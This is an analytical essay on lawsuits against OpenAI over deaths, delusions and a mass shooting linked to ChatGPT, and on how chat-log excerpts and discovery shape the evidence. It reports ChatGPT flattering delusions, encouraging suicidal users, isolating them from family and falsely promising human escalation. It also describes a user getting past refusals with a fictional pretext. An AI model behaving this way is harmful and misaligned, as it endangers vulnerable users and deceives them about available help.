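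His last conversation with ChatGPT ran for more than four and a half hours. He made clear that he intended to end his life that night. ChatGPT answered with affection and praise, including for the note he had written. When he mentioned that he would miss his younger brother's graduation, it told him that this was "just timing". His parents believe that he was trying to talk himself out of suicide and that ChatGPT dismissed one of his reasons not to do it.

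They count five times that ChatGPT told Zane "i love you" and one mention of 988, the crisis line. In the final 17 minutes, Zane wrote what looked like a last goodbye eight times. ChatGPT's first two replies encouraged him, the next five said a human would take over, and the last was another affectionate farewell. KTVZ, an Oregon station that carried CNN's reporting, also found that the hotline number first appeared after about four and a half hours, and quoted ChatGPT telling Zane, "I'm not here to stop you."

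This log is stronger evidence than Sewell Setzer's last exchange because Zane had stated his intention plainly, while Sewell's family had to argue about what "home" meant. Zane's parents also attached a transcript of the whole conversation to their complaint, so anyone can check their counts and read the replies they did not quote. The June messages about his family are excerpts, so readers can't check them the same way.

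*Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a later suit, describes a briefer version of the same behavior. According to the suit, a woman named Alice told GPT-4o that she saw no other way out of her pain. GPT-4o replied that if someone else had told it all this, it would probably feel the same as she did. Alice died hours later.

### Joshua Enneking and the promise of human help

The messages telling Zane that a human would take over were false. On 4 July, after an earlier message of this kind, he asked ChatGPT whether it could really hand the conversation to a human. ChatGPT said it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation got heavy.

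Even that explanation may be wrong, because a language model has no reliable knowledge of the software around it. The log alone isn't enough to determine whether OpenAI wrote the message or the model made it up. The defect would be different in each case, since OpenAI would have either promised a service it did not provide or failed to prevent a dangerous kind of fabrication.

A false promise of this kind is central to Karen Enneking's case against OpenAI. Her son Joshua was 26 when he died by suicide in August 2025. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law write in their case summary, *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, that ChatGPT had told him that if he described imminent plans for suicide, the chat would be escalated so that police could intervene. He spent hours giving it those details on the day he died, which the lawyers call a cry for help, but nobody came.

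If the account is accurate, ChatGPT did a different kind of harm here than in the other cases. Joshua would have had reason to think he was already asking for help, and so less reason to call someone who could have helped.

OpenAI has partly confirmed that such a promise would have been untrue. In a blog post that Techdirt describes as a response to the Raine suit, the company wrote that it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police. Al-Sibai quotes the same post as saying that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who planned to harm others, and might refer imminent threats to law enforcement. So Enneking's lawyers go too far when they write that there was "no human review system", because by the time of the post there was one for threats to others.

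The post does not show that ChatGPT made Joshua the promise. That depends on the exact words in his log, which the lawyers' summary only paraphrases. The wording matters because "may be reviewed" and "will be sent to the police" are very different statements. The summary is also careless in places. An update on the page refers to "Hannah's case", apparently copied from a summary of Hannah Madden's suit.

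*Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a newer complaint brought by a living user, may offer a better legal fit for such promises. It includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which rests on the rule that someone who takes on a protective task, even voluntarily, must perform it with reasonable care.

### Allan Brooks's mathematical discovery

Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms. According to *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025), he came to believe over the next three weeks that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. He says he had no history of mental illness.

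The complaint describes a gradual escalation. Brooks remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It named his theory "chronoarithmics" and suggested it might reframe some of the deepest mysteries in mathematics. Within a week it recommended a paid subscription so that they could "collaborate almost like lab partners". It then told him the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks sent warnings, which ChatGPT helped draft, to the National Security Agency and the Canadian police. When nobody answered, ChatGPT told him at least one security agency was probably watching him.

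Brooks says he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and that it reassured him every time. Once, when he asked whether he sounded delusional, its reply began, "Not even remotely crazy." When he said his brother thought he was manic, ChatGPT conceded that it would look that way from outside. It then told him that he was neither manic nor delusional and didn't need his brother to believe him.

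This is a clear case of sycophancy, because ChatGPT endorsed something false when Brooks had asked it for the truth. His claim would be disproved if even one of the 50 answers were honest. His lawyers cite an independent analysis of the log, which also found that ChatGPT heavily validated him.

Brooks began to come out of the delusion when he described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. This helps his case because it suggests that a competing product could give a safer answer. But Gemini had only his description, while ChatGPT was responding to weeks of its own earlier claims. A fair test would give both products the same history, since ChatGPT might have given the same answer as Gemini in a new conversation with its memory turned off.

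When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it resisted at first, then said it had reinforced a false narrative. His lawyers also make too much of this reply, presenting it under a heading about ChatGPT and OpenAI acknowledging the manipulation. A chatbot that agrees with its user will also agree when the user accuses it of something, so the reply is more sycophancy and is little evidence of what OpenAI knew.

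ChatGPT then told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI's safety team for human review. OpenAI later confirmed that users cannot trigger such a review through ChatGPT. At least three of these complaints describe a false promise of human attention, and in one of them the user is alive to testify about it.

Brooks also has evidence from outside the chat. When he emailed OpenAI, a support agent replied that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". This is closer to an admission than anything ChatGPT wrote, although the agent may have been responding to his description without having studied the log.

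The danger of a reinforced false belief depends on the subject. Brooks lost his reputation and some of his business over a false theory of numbers, but the same agreeableness about an illness could be fatal. The *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed a user named Scott with a nervous-system disorder, wrote him a recovery plan, and convinced him that seeing a doctor was unnecessary and might even kill him. His relatives were urging him to get medical care.

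### Mathias Habib and the claim that ChatGPT raised the subject

Adam and Zane both described suicidal thoughts that began before they used ChatGPT. Adam told it he had felt that way since he was about 11. Zane told his parents in August 2023, two months before his first chat, that he had once considered suicide in high school. OpenAI can argue that both young men were already ill when they started using ChatGPT, and that it did not cause their illness.

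The lawyers in the suit over Mathias Habib's death try to rule out that argument. In its October 2026 announcement, Tech Justice Law described him as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health issues, who was at the top of his class and liked hiking, painting and making films. The lawyers say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. They allege that ChatGPT turned its chats with him to philosophy "unprompted", and persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would set him free. His father, Charbel, said this took "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months".

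ChatGPT normally writes only in reply to a message, so "unprompted" presumably means that Mathias had not brought up suffering or death himself. Checking this would require the complete log rather than excerpts, because he might have asked an earlier question about the meaning of life in a conversation nobody quoted. A reader would also need to see what ChatGPT's memory had stored about him and whether he had deleted any chats.

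The claim that he had no earlier distress is harder to establish. A clean medical history and a police inquiry show only that nobody around him knew of a problem, and teenagers can hide one well. But if the log shows ChatGPT introducing these ideas to a boy who had asked about something else, his would be the most serious case of the group, because in the other logs ChatGPT validated ideas that users brought to it.

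The announcement does not say which model Mathias used. The San Francisco Focal dates his death to April 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. If he was talking to a newer model, his case would be evidence that the trouble did not end with GPT-4o.

### From recurring behavior to a design defect

A single terrible reply could be an accident, so like Garcia, the plaintiffs have to tie the replies to something the company built. The Raines plead both of California's tests for a design defect. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

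Their reasoning starts from the variety of users. A California schoolboy, a Texas graduate and a Canadian recruiter had little in common except the product. If ChatGPT flattered all of them and weakened their ties to their families, the likeliest common cause is ChatGPT. The plaintiffs then name four features that would produce this behavior:

- **Memory.** ChatGPT saves details about a user and draws on them in later chats. OpenAI turned this on by default. The plaintiffs say it made users feel that ChatGPT knew them better than any person could.
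- **Human-like manner.** ChatGPT writes "I understand" and "I'm here for you", and it claims to care.
- **Sycophancy.** It validates what the user says, even in a crisis.
- **Prompts to continue.** It ends replies with questions and offers. The Raines say their son's conversations eventually exceeded 650 messages a day.

The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT could have refused to continue a conversation about suicide, since it refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. They say OpenAI's published rules for the model made the problem worse by telling it both to refuse self-harm requests and to "assume best intentions". They allege that ChatGPT used its memory to keep Adam engaged but disregarded it when judging whether he was in danger.

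The copyright comparison is weaker than it looks, because recognizing a request for a famous book is much easier than judging a person's intentions over months of conversation. Cutting off a suicidal teenager at four in the morning might also do harm, whereas refusing a request for song lyrics does not. The Raines ask the court to order both automatic termination and notices to parents, and the notices seem to me the better idea for a child in Adam's position.

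The same allegations recur partly because of how the complaints were drafted. The Raine, Shamblin and Brooks complaints all give the same example of ChatGPT's human-like manner, a promise to be there with the "same voice, same stillness", and none of them shows who received it. Tech Justice Law worked on all three. The Brooks complaint alleges that OpenAI's conduct "caused fatal injury", although Brooks is alive. Both it and the Shamblin complaint explain the memory feature with a quotation about models reproducing their training data, which is not what the feature does. The number of complaints that describe a feature therefore partly reflects how often lawyers reused a paragraph. The quoted messages are better evidence of a pattern, since they differ from user to user.

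All three complaints also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive, but the admission concerned an update that OpenAI withdrew in late April 2025. Adam died on 11 April, before that update came out. Brooks's delusion began in May, and the worst of Zane's messages date from June and July. The admission shows that OpenAI knew its training choices could make a model too agreeable, but it does not describe the version that any of the three was using when the worst messages appeared.

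A test result gives the plaintiffs better support. The Raines cite OpenAI's August 2025 safety report for GPT-5 and say GPT-4o had a perfect score on refusing requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but scored only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Lawyers didn't choose the test conversations, and a conversation could count even if nobody was harmed. The result fits the plaintiffs' claim that the safeguards weakened as a conversation went on. But the test covered only self-harm instructions, so it can't show whether ChatGPT also turned users against their families.

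Logs are least useful for showing motive. The plaintiffs say OpenAI chose these features to keep people talking, and in *Carrier v. OpenAI* they describe a company racing to dominate its market "at any cost". A follow-up question looks the same in a log whether its designer wanted to be helpful or to increase usage. The plaintiffs need the company's own documents to show which motive OpenAI had.

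### A literary study of the filings

Researchers have begun to analyze the filings as texts. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) of the University of Bergen in Norway examined excerpts from the Raine and Shamblin complaints, shorter quotations from other suits, and press accounts of Brooks's chats. They used close reading, which means interpreting passages in detail, and did not count how often anything occurred.

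They call the behavior they found "affirmative narration". In improvised theater, a performer accepts what a partner offers and builds on it, a rule known as "yes, and". Improvisers also create tension by resisting each other. The authors argue that chatbots keep affirming without resisting, so they call the chatbot's version "yes, and yes". The chatbot first presents itself as a trustworthy character. It then draws on familiar story patterns, which the authors call masterplots, and gives the user a leading role. Finally, the story isolates the user by making them a misunderstood hero whose only loyal friend is the chatbot.

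Brooks is their clearest example. When he doubted himself because of his lack of schooling, ChatGPT compared him to self-taught inventors. When he asked for practical proof, the story became a thriller about broken encryption, and when the authorities ignored him, it became one about surveillance. In the suicide cases, the authors see the story of a lonely fighter moving toward a noble death, and they liken some of the messages ChatGPT sent Adam to the way groomers separate children from their families.

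Roine and colleagues state that they do not address whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. They also acknowledge that the lawyers built their own narrative by choosing excerpts that supported the case, and that Brooks, who now campaigns on the issue, probably selected his material too. This is a serious problem for a study of narrative, because if the excerpts in a complaint move steadily toward a tragic ending, the lawyers may have created some of that progression. Roine and colleagues nevertheless write that the mechanisms they describe are present in all interactions with such chatbots, which a handful of extreme cases cannot establish.

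An earlier example complicates the case against GPT-4o in particular. In February 2023, more than a year before GPT-4o existed, the journalist Kevin Roose published the full transcript of a two-hour conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him and told him to leave his wife. The chatbot dropped the romance when Roose asked for help buying a rake, which suggests that the user's side of a conversation also matters.

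The study's idea that ChatGPT introduces a new storyline whenever a user begins to doubt could be tested against Brooks's log. If it is right, new storylines should appear after his 50 or more requests for a reality check, and much less often elsewhere. Someone who did not know the theory could mark each change of storyline, and a second person could compare the marks with his requests.

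## The companies' answer and what excerpts leave out

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers argued that Adam's parents had picked out the worst parts of a long chat log, and that those parts were misleading without the rest. Few people could read the answer at first because, as Gizmodo noted, it was not yet on the court's website when the first news stories quoted it. Many of the quotations in circulation come from an NBC News report, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, so most readers know the defense only through passages a reporter chose from what the lawyers had chosen to include.

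### OpenAI's defense in the Raine case

Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times. In his last weeks, he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people and been ignored, according to Insurance Journal (2025), which carried Bloomberg's story. In the company's account, Adam was already in danger, ChatGPT kept giving him good advice, and the people who could have stepped in did not.

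The Raines agree that ChatGPT often mentioned help. Adam's father saw helpline messages again and again when he read the log, according to the Oman Observer. The family objects to what else ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI can't answer that objection by counting referrals. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when ChatGPT "gave him a pep talk and then offered to write a suicide note".

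The count is also uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that The Washington Post analyzed data from Adam's account, which the family's lawyers had provided, and found 74 warnings against suicide. Both numbers could be right, because OpenAI included replies that pointed Adam to "trusted individuals", and a reply suggesting that he talk to a relative might not count as a warning against suicide.

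To judge the number of referrals, we would need to know how often ChatGPT should have pointed him to help. By his parents' count, OpenAI's classifier flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. A hundred referrals would be roughly one for every four flagged messages, and 74 would be one for every five. The comparison is crude, because one referral can answer several messages in a row and some flagged messages may not have needed one, but it makes "more than 100 times" seem much less thorough.

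OpenAI also blamed the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". The log is weak evidence for this, since it records what Adam told ChatGPT about other people, not what they did. The argument is also awkward for OpenAI, because if Adam's distress was obvious to people who saw him at home and at school, it should have been at least as obvious in a log where he described it outright. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also asked him not to leave in view the sign he hoped someone would find.

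OpenAI also says Adam broke several rules in its terms of use: users under 18 need a parent's consent, and nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypass its safeguards. In its answer, the company attributes the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Lawyers list overlapping labels like these because a defendant can lose a defense by leaving it out of the answer.

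Edelson replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He seems to be right about the first two rules. Manufacturers generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee, and a company that bans using its chatbot for suicide and trains it to give out a crisis line has clearly foreseen that misuse. The age rule has a similar problem, because ChatGPT is popular for homework and many people who do homework are under 18.

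The rule against bypassing safeguards gives OpenAI a better argument. Adam got past some refusals by saying that he was "building a character", a false cover story that arguably deceived the chatbot. His parents say ChatGPT suggested the pretext. The full log should settle this by showing whether the pretext first appeared in his messages or ChatGPT's.

OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree to use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and not to rely on it as their only source of truth. That clause would fit a case about a wrong answer better than one about encouragement.

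Two of OpenAI's other arguments don't depend on the log. One relies on Section 230, a federal law that largely shields online platforms from suits over content that other people post. Courts have not settled whether the law covers chatbots, and OpenAI would have to explain why text written by its own model counts as someone else's. The company also says GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, while Edelson says OpenAI rushed it to market without full testing.

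### Two honest sets of excerpts from one log

Both sides can quote a log accurately and still leave readers with opposite impressions of it. For example, suppose the chatbot wrote half of the 4,000 messages in Martin's invented log. Of its 2,000 replies, 100 direct him to a crisis line, a doctor or his sister, and 20 are harmful, praising his plan to die or telling him that his family would not understand. The other 1,880 are about relativity, his job and what to cook.

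The lawyer for Martin's sister quotes 40 messages in the complaint: the 20 harmful replies and the 20 messages they answered. In its answer, the company reports the total of 100 referrals and prints the ten kindest in full. Both filings quote accurately, but someone who reads only the complaint will picture a chatbot that worked steadily to isolate Martin, while someone who reads only the answer will picture one that kept trying to get him to a doctor. Neither reader will guess that 94% of the replies were neither harmful nor referrals.

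The same reply can appear in both filings. Suppose the chatbot told Martin to call a crisis line and added that his sister would only make things worse. The company counts the crisis line advice as a referral, and the lawyer quotes the remark about his sister as relationship manipulation.

The totals also don't show the order of events. The table breaks down the same log by date and includes the number of messages in which Martin mentioned suicide. Each referral was a reply to one of those messages.

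| Period | Martin's messages mentioning suicide | Replies with a referral | Share of those messages that got a referral | Harmful replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months 1 to 4 | 80 | 70 | 88% | 1 |
| Months 5 to 7 | 60 | 26 | 43% | 7 |
| Month 8 | 60 | 4 | 7% | 12 |
| Whole log | 200 | 100 | 50% | 20 |

The company can truthfully say that the chatbot referred Martin to help 100 times, and his sister can reply that it did so only four times in the last month of his life. In this version, the safeguards weakened over the months. If the first and last rows were swapped, the totals would be the same, but the safeguards would have improved as Martin got worse, and his sister would have a much weaker case.

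The press accounts of OpenAI's answer give the total number of ChatGPT's referrals but not their dates. The Raines broke down the classifier's flags by week, but those flags apply to Adam's messages. Weekly counts of ChatGPT's referrals and Adam's messages about suicide, shown side by side, would reveal more than either side's quotations, and both sides have the records to produce them.

Even a perfect table would leave room for argument, because a jury and a researcher would use it to answer different questions. A jury has to decide whether the chatbot failed Martin, and for that purpose 100 good replies don't make up for one that helped to kill him. A researcher who wants to know how the chatbot usually behaves would care much more about the other 1,980.

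### Who holds the full log, and who can publish it

The company has the most complete copy of the conversations, though it may not keep deleted ones for long. OpenAI says it schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. If a family first contacts a lawyer two months after a death, the deleted chats may therefore no longer exist.

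The Raines had Adam's chat log before they sued, and they have published parts of it and shown other parts to reporters. In a blog post, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family's complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI said its answer to the complaint supplied that context, but it submitted the transcripts to the court under seal and said it had limited the sensitive material it quoted publicly.

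There are good reasons to seal a 16-year-old's private messages. But the seal, which OpenAI had requested, left the public unable to check the company's central claim that reading the full text would change people's minds. The judge and the Raines' lawyers could read the transcripts. J. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the Raines' lawyers, told Tuquero that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability.

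In an update to the same post, OpenAI reported that by 17 December 2025 the Raines had chosen to keep only a selected portion under seal, and said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The family's choice is some evidence that it quoted the log fairly, since people who have quoted a log misleadingly don't usually want strangers to read more of it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the family would still be choosing which portion to hold back.

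Outsiders can also ask a court to open its files. In a defamation suit against OpenAI in Georgia, a New York University law clinic that represented neither side asked the court to unseal part of the record. The *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) granted the request because nobody had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. But neither party had objected, and the privacy claim would be much stronger for a log of a teenager's last months.

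In October 2025, OpenAI also asked the Raines for a full list of attendees at Adam's memorial and any videos, photographs and eulogies, according to *OpenAI requested memorial attendee list in ChatGPT suicide lawsuit* (Bellan, 2025). The article relies on a document that the Financial Times obtained, and it suggests the company might want to subpoena friends and relatives.

The answer that followed partly explains the request. OpenAI wanted to argue that Adam had asked people for help and that they ignored him, and only those people can confirm or deny that. But a list of mourners is a clumsy way to find them. OpenAI could have asked the family to name his close friends and the adults he trusted. It is even harder to see what OpenAI could learn from the eulogies, which people wrote after his death and for a different purpose.

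### The Adams and Soelberg cases

In the suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, the parties dispute whether one side can see the chat log at all. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in August 2025 at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) dates the deaths to 3 August and says police found the bodies two days later.

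First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother. According to the suit, ChatGPT told him that she was using a printer in the house as a surveillance device against him, and it endorsed his belief that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

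The bank's lawyers didn't get these messages from OpenAI. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that Soelberg had posted several hours of video of himself scrolling through his chats. In the videos, ChatGPT tells him that he isn't mentally ill and that he has been chosen for a divine purpose. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. According to the suit, OpenAI declined to give the estate the full chat history.

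So the user chose these excerpts himself, before anyone had thought of a lawsuit. That rules out a lawyer picking them to win a case, but it introduces another bias. A man who believed ChatGPT had recognized his mission would want to post the replies that confirmed it, and would have had little reason to post one that told him to see a doctor.

The bank's lawyers nevertheless claim that ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. They can't know that without the full log, and one such suggestion in an unpublished chat would prove them wrong. Edelson, who also represents the bank, said the logs "promise to document that pattern in detail", but the estate had not obtained them.

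OpenAI's refusal to hand over the missing chats also doesn't prove that they are damning. Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate was asking for another person's private conversations, and a company might refuse that request whatever the chats contained. Now that the bank has sued, it can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce them.

Soelberg's own estate may have a better claim to his account. Its administrator, Emily Lyons, sued OpenAI separately in federal court on 29 December 2025, blaming ChatGPT for both deaths. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause her case because the bank's suit was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he wrote that the company's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that federal courts must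 give way to a parallel state case.

Seeborg's reasons affect how lawyers will quote the log, although he did not rule on what ChatGPT wrote or who may see the log. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that he said whether the model encouraged harm to others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI might also have known about one risk and not the other. The bank will therefore look for replies about Soelberg's mother, and Lyons will look for replies about suicide. A referral to a suicide hotline in the log could help OpenAI against Lyons but barely help it against the bank.

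Other people who never wrote to the chatbot have the same difficulty as Adams's estate. A plaintiff identified as Doe filed the *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), an emergency request for a court order that would make OpenAI preserve and hand over a user's complete chat logs. The order would also make the company block the user from ChatGPT and warn any other potential victims named in the logs.

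Courts can order companies to hand over chats despite privacy objections. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give 20 million user logs, with identifying details removed, to newspaper companies suing it over copyright. She said OpenAI had not shown that this endangered users' privacy, given the removal of those details and a protective order. Removing names wouldn't make Soelberg's log anonymous, since everyone involved knows whose it is, but a protective order could still let the bank's lawyers read it without making it public.

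### Five deaths with one diagnosis

Summaries can leave out as much as excerpts do. The plaintiffs' coordination petition of November 2025, in the San Francisco Superior Court file, describes each of the eight original cases in a few lines. The lawyers used the same words to explain all five deaths, attributing each to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". They probably pasted the wording from one summary to the next, since it lists death as a cause of death.

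"AI-related delusional disorder" isn't an established psychiatric diagnosis, and the petition names no doctor who applied it to any of the five. The term reasonably describes what Allan Brooks says happened to him. But the published messages from Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin are about despair and isolation, and show little sign of a fixed false belief. Anyone who used the petition to count deaths involving AI-related delusions would get five, but the true number could be much lower.

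The lawyers had a reason to make the cases look alike, because a judge is more likely to coordinate cases that involve the same questions. They wrote that there were no other "appreciable differences" between the cases, and that they expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in all eight. Eleven days later OpenAI filed its answer in Raine and relied heavily on Adam's history and his parents' lack of consent. The consent argument could apply to only one other person in the group, Amaurie Lacey, who was 17.

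The petition also states that discovery "has not begun in any of these cases". That appears to be wrong, because the press had reported OpenAI's request for the memorial list three weeks earlier, and a demand for documents from the other side is discovery. The mistake helped the lawyers who made it, since coordination is easier to justify when no case is far ahead of the others. But they may not have known about the request, because they no longer represented the Raines. That also means the lawyers who attributed a delusional disorder to Adam were not his family's lawyers.

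The wrong age and the wrong year in the petition look like mistakes made in haste. Joshua Enneking appears with two different ages, and somebody may have copied the wrong one, 32, from Hannah Madden's summary.

An opponent would usually point out mistakes like these. But OpenAI wanted coordination too, so it had little reason to argue that the eight cases were different. The judge didn't adopt the diagnosis when he granted the petition.

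### Test results that lawyers can keep to themselves

Lawyers also create new chats by testing a chatbot before they sue, as Garcia's side did with Character.AI. They choose which results to print, and a copyright case against OpenAI raised the question of whether they must hand over the rest.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. They attached an exhibit containing ChatGPT's summaries of the books and the prompts used to get them. OpenAI asked for all the tests, including those that did not support the authors' claims, and for the account settings the testers had used. The authors refused, citing the work-product rule, which protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit.

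In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to hand over everything. *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking*, by Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock, describes his reasoning. He considered the test results closer to bare facts than to legal strategy. Even if the rule protected them, he thought the authors had given up that protection by putting so many of the results in their complaint. The authors had suggested OpenAI could run its own tests, but Illman answered that OpenAI could not reproduce theirs without the exact prompts and settings.

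District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned the order on 8 August 2024. She held that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and revealed how the lawyers thought about the case, according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024). Courts almost never make a party disclose that kind of work product. She also held that publishing some of the results did not waive protection for the others, and that OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for them.

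The August ruling makes sense as a way to protect lawyers' thinking, but Illman's order would have produced better evidence. Suppose a tester holds 50 conversations with a chatbot, it behaves badly in three, and the complaint includes only those three. A reader would see the chatbot fail every time, though its failure rate was 6%. The other 47 would correct that impression, but under the ruling the plaintiff could probably keep them private.

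One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Inside Class Actions (2026) counts only a handful of recent decisions and says they suggest that the outcome depends on whether the prompts and outputs qualify as a lawyer's work product. Adam Raine's log would not qualify, since he wrote his messages for his own reasons and months before anyone sued. Safety tests that a company runs in its ordinary business generally would not qualify either. Tests that its lawyers commission for a lawsuit might qualify, which would let a defendant choose among its results in the same way.

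Garcia's recordings of her own tests can't show how often Character.AI's characters misbehaved unless her side also disclosed how many conversations it had held.

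## What discovery and internal documents add

Adam Raine's chat log can't show whether anyone at OpenAI saw the self-harm flags his parents counted. Plaintiffs need the company's records and sworn testimony from the people who made the decisions to find out what OpenAI knew about the risks and what it chose to do about them.

As of early December 2026, no internal OpenAI document appears to have become public through discovery in a suit over harm from ChatGPT. Most of what the public believes about decisions inside the company comes from news reports, former employees and lawyers' inferences. For example, the Raines allege that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week to launch ahead of a Google event. That claim goes back to anonymous employees who described the rush to The Washington Post in 2024. It may well be true, but nobody has yet said it under oath in public.

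### What plaintiffs can ask for

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the San Francisco plaintiffs will ask for internal safety evaluations, messages about product plans, and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose Martin's sister made the same request. A test report might show that the model endorsed delusions in long conversations, and its date would show whether the company knew before launch. Emails from the weeks before launch might show who asked for a delay and who refused.

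She would also want the moderation queue, the list of flagged conversations awaiting human review. It would show whether Martin's messages reached the queue, when somebody opened them, and what that person wrote.

Engagement metrics, which measure how often and how long people use a product, could help show a company's motive. A company might test two versions of a chatbot and find that the warmer one keeps users chatting 8% longer but does worse on a safety test. If managers chose the warmer version and gave the extra 8% as their reason, the plaintiff would have evidence of motive that no chat log could supply. If they chose it because users found it more helpful, the same records would support the company. The plaintiff's lawyer could ask the managers for their reason in a deposition, where witnesses answer questions under oath before trial.

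Lawyers can quote internal documents as selectively as chat excerpts, for example by citing one email that expresses concern and leaving out 200 that don't. Internal documents can also help the defendant. According to National Law Review, companies with well-documented safety testing will probably be in a much better position.

### The pause in San Francisco

In a discovery motion, one side asks a judge to force the other to hand something over. San Francisco Superior Court banned these motions during the February 2026 pause, which left plaintiffs with no way to press a request that OpenAI had refused. The court still required parties that had already started discovery to discuss disputed responses in good faith. OpenAI had filed its own request to pause, and the judge canceled the hearing on it as unnecessary.

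The pause was set to end when Judge Schulman took over, which he had done by August. He said then that he would restructure the plaintiffs' new leadership team if its members couldn't work together, according to MLex. Such a team usually handles discovery for the whole group, so that 30 sets of lawyers don't each question the same engineer. Its appointment late in the summer suggests that shared discovery was still at an early stage. No deposition or order forcing OpenAI to produce internal records appears to have become public since then.

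Plaintiffs in federal court may get documents sooner than those in state court. In April, according to Daily Journal (2026), Judge Seeborg refused to halt the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, because he had "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve all of its issues. Documents from that suit about GPT-4o's design would also interest the San Francisco plaintiffs, but a protective order might prevent the estate's lawyers from sharing them.

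### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. The company says it didn't learn about the second account until after the shooting.

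In April 2026, seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. According to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), their two main accusations are that OpenAI should have reported the shooter's account and that GPT-4o was a defective product because it reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them. One of the suits is on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was catastrophically injured in the shooting.

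Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. The new plaintiffs repeated the earlier claims and added an allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team had decided not to call the police. That team handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported the allegation and the company's denial.

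The claims about what happened inside OpenAI have different sources, and some have much better support than others.

| Claim | Who makes it | What the other side says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An automated system flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning" | The Gebala complaint, April 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it banned the account that month |
| Safety staff saw a credible threat and urged the company to tell the police | Complaints from April and September | OpenAI said in February that it had considered a referral, but that the account did not meet its threshold |
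| The global affairs team overruled the safety staff | The September complaints | OpenAI denies that politics or public relations played any part |
| Lehane or someone under him made the decision, and Altman ratified it | The complaint of Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher, "on information and belief" | OpenAI says Lehane was not involved |
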